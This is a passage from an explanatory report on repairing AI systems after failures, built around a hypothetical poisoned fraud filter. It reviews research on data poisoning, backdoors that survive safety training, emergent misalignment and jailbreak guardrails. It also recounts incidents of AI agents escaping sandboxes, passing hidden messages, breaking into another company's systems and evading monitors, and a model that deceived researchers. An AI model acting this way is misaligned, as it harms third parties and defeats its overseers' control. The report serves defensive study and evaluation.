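The company could also look for the 400 missing examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find such examples, starting from a single input that the model misjudged because of the attack. Here, that input might be a fraudulent payment that the filter approved and the cardholder later reported.

The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular decision. Used directly, they often fail to identify the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues therefore change the misclassified image, for instance by blurring or rotating it, give it a random label and calculate the influences again. These changes break the connection with the attack, so the influence of the poisoned examples falls each time. A clean example's influence may fall after some changes but usually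 not after nearly all of them, so they repeat the test with many changes and flag the examples whose influence falls almost every time.

The experiments used 125 to 500 poisoned photos and three kinds of attack, including one that leaves every label correct. Δ-Influence led to better unlearning than five other detection methods in every setting tested. The company can't blur or rotate a payment as it could a photo, so it would have to devise suitable changes for payments.

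False alarms also did little harm to retraining in these experiments, whereas SSD and SCRUB lost much of their accuracy when the list of suspects included many clean photos. So if the company intends to replay the twenty nights, it can flag examples generously. Mistakenly discarding 2,000 legitimate payments would remove only about 1% of the legitimate data, but missing 400 poisoned ones could preserve the backdoor.

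### When the company finds all of the poison

Exact retraining is reliable when all the bad data has been identified, but the faster methods can still fail. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model trained to judge film reviews. The methods were given every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None of them matched retraining across all the attacks.

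Which methods appeared to work depended on the attack. In one attack, 1,250 poisoned photos cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.62%. Continuing to train on clean photos raised it to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% achieved by retraining. But the same treatment usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even when overall accuracy stayed competitive. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the bad examples, left the classifier no better than guessing in the first attack. It helped the classifier against some of the other attacks, but helped GPT-2 much less.

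Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a tracer to reveal residue that causes no visible errors. They added random noise ξ to some training examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the gradient g, which describes how the model's error changes with small changes to the original example, and compared it with the noise:

I = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|)

Here ε is the size of the noise, and g · ξ is large when the two point in the same direction. If the model had never been trained on the noise, the value of I would average about zero over many examples. An average above zero shows that the noise still influences the model.

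The usual check on unlearning is a membership test, which looks for suspiciously low error on the deleted examples. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard version of this test, but the tracer showed that none had fully removed the examples' influence. A company that relied on the membership test could therefore accept a filter that the deleted examples still influenced.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poison moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a small computing budget may be too little to bring them back. Poison may also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect. A filter with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen:

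score = u × (amount) + v × (1 if the payment has the fraudsters' merchant code, otherwise 0)

The attack changes v. In a batch with no payments that carry the code, the second term is always zero, so the error doesn't depend on v and training leaves v unchanged. A thousand such batches would not repair the filter, but a few correctly labelled payments with the code would start to. This example is extreme because real filters have many overlapping weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested their explanations on simple linear and logistic models, so these explanations may not account for everything in larger networks.

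*MUBox* (2025), another comparison of unlearning methods in which all the poisoned data was known, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled photos but not when removing 5,000.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Developers of large language models often can't retrain from scratch, so they try to train the bad behaviour away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early warning about this approach, Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors that made them write code with security holes, then applied safety training by reinforcement learning. The backdoors stayed active, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts.

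Later results vary. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor slowly weaken as they continued training on clean text, while other researchers found that poisoning could survive later training. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive repair. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes an attack that chooses a trigger for which the backdoor and the ordinary task change the weights in similar directions, so ordinary training is less likely to weaken the backdoor. Experiments with simple backdoors may therefore overestimate how well a repair would work against a capable attacker.

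### The quick cure for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment looks much easier to repair. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The version trained on insecure code, described earlier, did well on the main test again after training on only a few hundred harmless examples.

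The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and found that a pattern linked to toxic characters in text became more active after the bad training. Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged versions misbehave less. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening single patterns made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them brought damaged models almost back to normal.

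Vetter and colleagues traced these patterns to stories about villains and domination in ordinary web text. The fine-tuning may have made an existing character more active, which would explain why the repair is so quick, since it only has to make that character less active. The character would remain in the repaired model, but it is in the undamaged model too, so its presence alone isn't residue. The damage would have left residue if the repaired model could be pushed back into that character more easily than a model that had never been damaged.

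Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a repaired model would become misaligned again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The repair at first seemed remarkably effective, because misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

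But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The model may have been responding partly to the style of the training data. Their experiment used one model and small sets of additional weights, so it doesn't refute the OpenAI result. It does show that a rapid repair can depend on an accidental feature of the data.

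*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training then avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Operators who saved snapshots during a harmful fine-tuning run might therefore find one that has most of the new skill without the misalignment.

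### A trigger nobody planted

Repair training can leave a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* describes versions of GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without any of this training had a rate of zero.

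A rate of 0.41% is low, and the repair had clearly helped a lot. In a related experiment, GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same prompt. But the remaining problem is easy to miss. A tester who sampled 100 answers with the right prompt would see no misaligned ones about two times in three (0.9959^100 ≈ 0.66), and would have almost no chance of finding the problem with only the standard questions.

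The trigger can also be something that no one would think to test. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model showed no misalignment on the standard questions, which included "Hey I feel bored on a road trip." When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Nobody had designed fishing as a trigger, but it became one because only the poisonous recipes involved fish.

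The same thing could happen to the fraud filter. If most of the poisoned payments arrived at night, the filter might associate the false label with the hour as well as the merchant code. A repair that used only daytime payments with the code could then leave part of the backdoor working at night.

### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Even a thorough repair may wear off when the model resumes learning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) describes one reason, which it calls elasticity. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of general text (pretraining), then from a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. The paper treats training as data compression, so a model that has learned a dataset well can encode it compactly. It finds that when further training disturbs the model, the change in how well it compresses a dataset is inversely related to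 the dataset's size. If the pretraining text were 1,000 times larger than the set of examples of good behaviour, the model would lose its fit to those examples much faster than its fit to the pretraining text.

According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this account predicts that models will resist the initial safety training, and that models with more safety training will drift back faster once something disturbs them. Ji and colleagues' experiments supported the account. Undoing safety training produced consistently lower training error than the safety training itself, which suggests that the undoing was easier. Larger models lost their good behaviour faster at first and then more slowly.

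Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity throughout training because of the cost, and their theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed. Elasticity may also sometimes help, since damage from a small fine-tuning run is a thin layer on top of pretraining, just as a repair is, and could wear off in the same way. But drifting back towards pretraining wouldn't remove poison in the pretraining text itself.

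Relearning experiments show a similar difference. Researchers apply unlearning to a model, briefly train it on some of the facts it was meant to forget, and test whether it recovers the others. In one series of tests, the model recovered facts from pretraining, so unlearning had only hidden them. It did not recover randomly generated birthdays it had learned in fine-tuning, which unlearning seems to have removed.

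### Why these results can all be true

The experiments differ in how the damage was introduced. A patch backdoor depends heavily on a few weights, which Potion can shrink. Pawelczyk and colleagues included attacks that spread their influence through slight changes to many correctly labelled photos. SSD, the method behind Potion, did not completely remove the effects of those attacks. Emergent misalignment seems to strengthen a pattern that pretraining had already created, so a small change in the opposite direction has a large effect.

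Emergent misalignment and backdoors also differ in whether a trigger hides the damage. Training corrects behaviour that shows up during training. A model with emergent misalignment gives bad answers to many ordinary questions, so almost any harmless example contradicts what it would have done. A model with a backdoor already behaves well on examples that lack the trigger, so training on them has little to correct. This is probably the main reason that a few hundred examples could reverse emergent misalignment while much longer training left the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors in place.

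Whether anyone notices the remaining damage depends on the test. The OpenAI study and *Conditional misalignment* both repaired versions of GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code, and both found very little misbehaviour on standard questions. Their results differ only on prompts that resemble the insecure code. The repair worked for most users, but someone who asks for answers in a code format could still see the old behaviour.

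### Comparing a repaired model with a clean one

These disputes would be easier to settle if researchers always compared the repaired model with an otherwise identical one that was never damaged. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) creates such a reference by rolling the model back and replaying clean data, and treats the result as the best that any repair could achieve.

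The company could run this comparison as an experiment on isolated copies. It would start from a snapshot it trusts and replay twenty nights of legitimate payments several times, which produces a group of clean filters. It would then repeat the replays with 2,000 poisoned examples of its own, apply the proposed repair with only 1,600 of them identified, and put both groups through the same tests. The results might look like this:

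| Test | Clean filters | Repaired filters |
|---|---|---|
| Approve fraud with the merchant code | 2–4% | 2–4% |
| Approve the same fraud at unusual hours | 2–4% | 8–11% |
| Approve fraud with the code after one more night that includes 20 poisoned examples | 3–6% | 50–65% |

In these invented figures, the first test would suggest that the repair had worked, but the second reveals a remaining trigger, and the third shows that the backdoor was close to returning.

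A difference between the groups could also come from the repair method. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned and retrained models can respond differently to slightly altered inputs even when all the deleted data were clean. To check for this, the company can train another group of filters with 2,000 extra legitimate examples in place of the poison. It then uses the same repair to remove those examples. If these filters also approve more fraud at unusual hours, the repair is causing the problem.

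A company that has a filter it knows to be clean doesn't need the repaired one, so the experiment is useful for choosing a repair method in advance, or for checking a quick method before relying on it in later incidents. Developers of very large models usually can't afford a clean copy and would have to run the experiment on smaller models. The results may mislead them, because the two models with consistent emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters.

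After a real attack, the company can't be sure that its reference is clean. If the engineers missed 400 poisoned examples, a replay on the remaining data may produce filters with the same backdoor, and the repaired filter could match them perfectly. In the experiment, the company knows every poisoned example because it planted them, so it can also measure how many its engineers would have missed.

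## Whether systems changed after an incident fail less often

The case for changing a system during recovery depends on the prediction that a system its operators improved will fail less often than one they only restored. Researchers have tested part of this prediction by teaching a system about one attack and then trying others on it. Some AI products that companies brought back after public failures soon failed again.

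### Learning from a single example

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to help with something its developers trained it to refuse. Many companies use a guardrail, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks harmful ones. By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggested spending less effort on building a guardrail that withstands every attack and more on retraining the guardrail quickly after each new jailbreak.

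Their best method starts with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. Another language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tune the guardrail on these together with harmless requests. They tested the fine-tuned guardrail in front of three language models. Attacks of the kinds used in training succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and new variants of them 93.6% less often. For one variant, the guardrail was trained on harmful requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher or as computer character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code.

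Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the guardrail was trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when all the imitations were used.

The retrained guardrail blocked harmless requests only slightly more often than before. But the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may partly have adapted to that collection.

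The guardrail had also seen an example of each of the six kinds before the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning about ciphers helps against an unrelated trick. For the payments company, the Morse code test is like fraudsters switching to another merchant code rather than inventing a new kind of fraud.

### Protection against unrelated attacks

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) automates more of the process, with a guardrail that flags unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. It reached its best results against most new jailbreaks after 2 to 38 small updates, with a median of 2, and lost very little of what it had learned. However, it can learn only from attacks that look unfamiliar.

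*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the test that *Rapid Response* lacked. The study followed a commercial guardrail made by Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers. Between April and June 2026, their system retrained the guardrail six times, each time for a threat that had got past it in customers' traffic. After each round, they also tested the guardrail on the threats it had not yet been trained on.

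Each version received a score from 0 to 100 on a measure called F1, which falls when the guardrail misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The middle column shows the effect of training only on other threats.

| Threat, in order of training | Original guardrail | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
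| Misinformation about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

For the last five threats, training on other threats raised the score by 6.7 points on average, and training on the threat itself added another 36.3. Some protection carried over from one threat to another, but not nearly enough to rely on. The 6.7 points may also partly reflect a larger training set or chance differences between versions.

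Protection carried over much better to other forms of the same attack. The guardrail was trained on Sangfor's examples of requests disguised with mathematical symbols. Its score on LogicBreak, a published attack that uses a similar disguise, then rose from 77.30 to 92.36. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' results for variants.

Ming and colleagues also ran *AdaptiveGuard* on their tests. It did fairly well on jailbreaks but scored only 18.80 on misinformation about territory. They attribute the low score to requests that read like ordinary text and so never triggered an update. They were comparing a rival with their own product, but the explanation is plausible, and it applies to any system that learns only from attacks it detects.

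Retraining was faster than manual work and had few side effects. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand. On six general safety tests, the final guardrail scored slightly higher than the original on five and 0.24 points lower on the other. Retraining could also make the guardrail less restrictive. The version trained on role-play blocked under 2% of harmless role-play requests, compared with 67% for the original.

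In the fifth round, an extra stage of training improved the guardrail's scores on all five threats it had been trained on, but lowered its score on mathematical symbols, which it had not been trained on, from 73.19 to 68.67. This may not be a general pattern, because the score on at least one untrained threat rose slightly in the other round that used this stage. But operators who tested only the known threats in the fifth round would have missed the decline.

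Sangfor's procedure combines two of the recovery targets. Each round returns the weights to the same base model, then trains it on all the examples kept from earlier rounds. Each new version differs because that collection grows. If a round goes badly, the company can discard it, and no trace remains in the next version. Ming and colleagues deliberately keep a step in which a person confirms each new threat before training starts, because it makes the system harder to poison.

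For 14 of 15 new threats over two months, a new version of the system met a target score on test examples. The system failed twice on the other threat, an attack in a language with little training data, and handed it to staff. The test scores don't measure whether attacks on customers became rarer. The number of new threats also suggests that attackers, or at least new kinds of misuse, kept coming.

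### Fast repair after slow detection

Retraining in a day helps little if nobody notices the attack for weeks. Suppose fraudsters bring out one new trick at a time, and each works until the company repairs the filter. Then

share of time exposed = (days to notice + days to repair) / (days between new tricks)

With a new trick every 30 days:

| Days to notice | Days to repair | Share of time exposed |
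|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 4 | 30% |

The payments company took twenty days to notice its attack, so it would gain far more from better detection than from faster retraining.

Even fast detection isn't enough where one failure can do great harm. Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly for cases where each failure is minor and operators have time to learn from it. A company can accept a few $100 frauds while it learns to prevent them, but not a single answer that helps someone carry out a massacre.

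### Tay, GPT-4o and Grok

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and took it offline within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. The company said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. About a week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, before establishing that it was ready. Tay misbehaved again, and Microsoft took it offline for good.

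In April 2025, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an older version because an update had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns like theirs block a launch. The restored version was also sycophantic to some degree. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that the new model gave fewer sycophantic answers than GPT-4o.

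xAI's chatbot Grok failed again after the company promised better safeguards. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI traced this to a change that had been active for 16 hours in the code around the language model. It removed the code and restructured that part of the system.

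A few days later, xAI had to repair Grok 4, its new model. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found posts about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler", a name Grok had used for itself during that incident. xAI had cleaned up Grok's instructions, but Grok could still read about the incident online. A company that repairs a system with web access may therefore need to test it on questions about the failure.

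### OpenAI's three restarts in 2026

The most detailed public record concerns OpenAI's research systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in training and testing got out of their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers they run in. In May and June, agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software. Their activity caused an outage of that service on 4 July.

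The security team blocked a route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and found another way to leave messages. Over the next few days, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a test of restoring function without changing the model. The service worked again, but the agents still faced tasks they couldn't solve and still looked for ways to cheat. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the people leading the July response didn't know how significant this was, and they repaired an outage when the larger problem was the agents' behaviour.

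OpenAI restarted work twice more that year, after much larger changes:

| | Early July | August | 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the repair | Agents caused an outage | Agents broke into Hugging Face | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error |
| Main changes | Blocked one route, removed credentials, rebuilt the service | Strengthened isolation, extended monitoring, expanded alignment training | Patched software, barred internet access, improved monitoring and shutdown |
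| Check before restarting | OpenAI describes none | Simulated attacks on the research systems, smaller training runs | Teams of agents tried to break out |
| Next known escape | By 8 July | September | None reported by 24 October |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restarted reinforcement learning in stages in August, after pausing it for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It resumed smaller runs first, under stricter controls, and restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI had also quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the breach.

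These changes were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the breach cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also reported delays to its research.

To check whether its models had improved, OpenAI gave them some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the breach, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra, a newer model, in none. The difference is striking, but these are two different models, and Astra's designers knew about the incident. Astra's true rate may also be above zero, since a model that attempts no attacks in 100 tests, for example, could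 still have a true rate as high as about 3%.

In simulations that isolated the effect of safeguards, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT. This supports changing the safeguards first, as the payments company could do with its limit on examples from each merchant.

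OpenAI also ran its current monitors on records of the July incident and concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors, so the result is like a guardrail's score on an attack it has just trained on. The guardrail experiments suggest that scores on unrelated attacks would be lower.

In September, another research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the tests that followed, in which OpenAI's own agents used previously unknown flaws to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on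 1 October. It said the agents had not found an easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

The September escape seems to have done much less damage than the one in July, when agents were active for 11 days between regaining internet access and setting off the alert that led to the investigation. Better monitoring, a less persistent model, or luck may explain the difference. The August changes didn't prevent another escape, but they may have made it easier to contain.

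### GPT-6.1 Astra and retirement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

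Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, explains why OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra before launch. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had improved in some ways and was less prone to avoid tasks, but it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorised limits or for telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date.

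Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its authorised limits. The planned successor fell short on staying within those limits. An improvement made after an incident may be lost in the next round of development, so developers need to repeat the tests on every new version.

Retiring a system makes sense when no available version meets the recovery target and something else can do the work. OpenAI's customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The payments company could retire its filter only if simple rules and human reviewers could handle the payments without blocking too many honest ones or letting through too much fraud.

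Retirement also makes it harder to tell from the returning systems whether repairs work. Suppose ten products have had incidents, and five have a 40% chance of failing again within a year while the other five have a 10% chance. If all ten return, the expected failure rate is 25%. If the companies retire the five riskier products, the expected rate among the rest is 10%, although no product has improved. Retirement has reduced the harm, but someone who looked only at the returning products could wrongly credit repairs for the lower rate.

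### Why the public record can't settle the question

None of these cases has a comparison group. For example, nobody knows how many escapes OpenAI would have had in September if it had made no changes in August. Companies also tend to make changes after an unusually bad period, and a calmer period would often follow even without them.

A short quiet period is weak evidence. The agents' return to the internet in July and the September escape were roughly ten weeks apart. Suppose escapes happened at random once every 70 days on average, and the changes before the October restart achieved nothing. The chance of no escape in the following 23 days would still be

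e^(−23/70) ≈ 0.72

Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 210 days without an incident. By then OpenAI would probably be running different models, so the record would no longer describe the repaired system.

The number of incidents can also mislead when companies use their systems more and watch them more closely. These figures are invented:

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
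|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 4 million |
| Unauthorised actions | 20 | 40 |
| Share that the company notices | 25% | 75% |
| Incidents on record | 5 | 30 |

The company records six times as many incidents, but unauthorised actions have fallen from 20 to 10 per million runs. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. That number partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searched. More capable models also make failure rates harder to compare, because safeguards that contain one model may fail against the next.

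Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has published an unusual amount of unflattering detail, and it let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that their pilot review found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

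The payments company could get better evidence if it ran separate filters in twenty regions. It could restore all of them and add the merchant limit to ten chosen at random, then to the other ten a month later. If fraud fell more in the first ten during that month, a change of season would be unlikely to explain the difference. Fraudsters might move to the unprotected regions, though, which would exaggerate the benefit. The company should therefore also check whether total fraud fell.

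### Reported growth and measured growth

After an incident, companies usually say what they have learned and how they are now stronger. People often say similar things after a trauma. Psychologists call this kind of positive change post-traumatic growth, and they usually measure it by asking people afterwards how much they have changed, for example in their relationships or appreciation of life. To answer accurately, people have to remember what they were like before.

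In 2009, the psychologist Patricia Frazier and her co-authors checked such answers against measurements from before the event. They gave students questionnaires about these areas of life and repeated them some weeks later. The 122 students who had gone through a traumatic event in between also filled in a standard questionnaire about how much they had grown because of it.

The growth that students reported was mostly unrelated to the change in their scores between the two measurements. Students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, and those whose scores improved tended to have become less distressed. Students who reported more growth also tended to look for something positive in bad events, which suggests that reporting growth was partly a way of coping.

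The study followed students for a short time, and growth after trauma may take years, so the study doesn't rule it out. The before and after measurements were also self-reported, although students described their present lives rather than estimating how much they had changed. Still, the study is a good reason to measure improvement rather than rely on later accounts of it.

The payments company can measure improvement by running the day-40 filter and the changed filter on the same set of attacks, including several that neither was trained on. If the changed filter does better only against false labels from the fraudsters' old merchant code, the company has fixed one weakness. If it also does better against the unfamiliar attacks, without blocking more legitimate payments, the company has some evidence of general improvement.

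## How to define a recovery target and check that it was met

The payments company should write its recovery target before any incident, while nobody knows which limits a repaired filter will struggle to meet.

### What the target contains

The limits in this example are invented, but someone could check every one of them.

| Part of the target | For the fraud filter |
|---|---|
| State covered | Weights, optimiser values, data store, training code and settings, all in one consistent version, with new access keys |
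| Required performance | Each week, the filter catches at least 90% of fraud, blocks at most 1.5% of honest payments in any customer group, and sends reviewers at most 200 payments a day |
| Forbidden behaviour | Approving frauds with one merchant code over 5 percentage points more often than similar frauds with other codes; doing anything except approving, blocking or referring a payment |
| Permitted loss of learning | Within 14 days of detection, the filter has learned from at least 95% of the legitimate examples received since the snapshot |
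| Time allowed | The known harm stops within 4 hours of detection, a tested filter decides some payments within 3 days, and full service and nightly learning resume within 14 days |
| Evidence required | Results of all the checks, including failed attempts, and a list of the examples the engineers removed |
| Sign-off | The head of fraud operations and a risk officer who took no part in the repair |

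Forbidden behaviour has its own row so that good average results can't make up for a backdoor. The permitted loss lets the engineers discard up to 9,900 of the 198,000 legitimate examples, so they can remove doubtful ones without proving that each is bad. The company also needs a plan in case no version passes in time, such as falling back on simple rules and human reviewers.

The limits should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, takes this approach in a framework for its examiners, and points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A filter that can freeze accounts therefore needs a stricter target than one that can only refer payments to staff, even if both use the same model.

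Sometimes the company may have good reason to use a filter that misses a limit, because every alternative is worse. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers such decisions for developers of advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want operators to document the decision to resume and the remaining risk they accept. The two people who sign could name the missed limit, give their reasons and set a date for meeting it, while leaving the original target unchanged.

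### Recovery time and recovery point

Operators of ordinary software usually set two limits in advance. The recovery time objective is the longest that a service may be unavailable. The recovery point objective is the longest period before the failure for which data may be lost. If that period is one day, a nightly backup is enough to meet the objective.

The recovery time objective is designed for outages, but the poisoned filter kept scoring payments and approved the wrong ones. The company therefore has to decide when recovery time starts and ends. The example target starts it at detection and sets separate deadlines for stopping the harm, returning to tested decisions and learning again. Learning needs a deadline because a frozen filter falls further behind as fraud changes. If that deadline is too short, the engineers may restart training on data they haven't finished sorting.

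Measuring recovery time from detection leaves out the twenty days before it, when customers were already losing money. The company can set a separate limit for detection, for example that staff should notice a planted test attack within five days. It can test this by running such attacks on an isolated copy of the system.

The recovery point needs a bigger change. With nightly snapshots, the company could have promised a recovery point of one day, but on day 60 its last clean snapshot was twenty days old. To promise a recovery point of seven days for poisoning, the company would have to detect poisoning within a week and keep its snapshots for more than a week.

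The company also needs separate recovery points for its records and for what the filter has learned from them. A rollback leaves all the records intact, and replaying them can restore most of the lost learning. The table therefore gives a date along with the permitted loss.

Days are a poor measure of lost learning, because the filter may learn less from twenty quiet days than from three days of a new fraud. The company could instead limit the loss of performance, for instance by requiring the restored filter to perform within two percentage points of a newer clean version on the same recent payments.

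### The resilience curve

A deadline treats a filter that misses 10% of fraud during recovery the same as one that misses half. Michel Bruneau and co-authors (2003) measured both the depth and the length of a loss in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, which deals with recovery from earthquakes. They plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), as a percentage over time. It drops when the earthquake strikes at t₀ and climbs back by t₁. The loss of resilience is the area between the curve and full quality:

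R = ∫ from t₀ to t₁ of [100 − Q(t)] dt

A larger R is worse. No fraud filter catches everything, so for the payments company it makes sense to replace 100 with a desired level, L(t):

R = ∫ from t₀ to t₁ of max[L(t) − Q(t), 0] dt

Let Q be the percentage of fraud the filter catches. In the earlier cost example, the poisoned filter caught 95 of 110 frauds a day, or about 86%, and the day-40 snapshot caught 102, or about 93%. Suppose the company uses that snapshot for four days and then a replayed filter that catches 95%. If the desired level stays at 95%, the loss is

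(95 − 86) × 20 + (95 − 93) × 4 = 188

The total is 188 units, where one unit is one extra percentage point of frauds missed for one day. With 110 frauds a day of $100 each, that is roughly 200 extra missed frauds, or about $20,000. Of the 188 units, 180 built up before the attack was detected. Noticing the attack five days sooner would avoid 45 units, while cutting the time on the old snapshot from four days to one would avoid 6.

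The desired level may also move during the incident. A clean filter might have learned enough after day 40 to catch 97% of fraud. Or fraud might have become harder to spot, so that even a clean filter would have caught only 92%. To keep the sums simple, the level changes on day 41 and then stays the same:

| Period | Fraud caught | Loss if the level is 95% | Loss if it is 97% | Loss if it is 92% |
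|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 41 to 60, poisoned filter | 86% | 180 | 220 | 120 |
| Days 61 to 64, day-40 snapshot | 93% | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Days 65 to 74, replayed filter | 95% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 188 | 256 | 120 |

The filter's results are the same in all three columns, but the date of recovery depends on the level. At 92%, the filter recovers on day 61, when the company loads the snapshot. At 95%, it recovers on day 65. At 97%, it hasn't recovered by day 74, and the loss keeps growing by 2 units a day.

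An earlier-state target can use a fixed level set at the old performance, and a functional target can use one set at the required minimum. A clean-history target needs a level that changes over time. The company can only estimate that level, for example from a replay or from a filter in a country that the fraudsters ignored. It should choose the method in advance so that it can't later pick whichever level gives the earliest recovery date.

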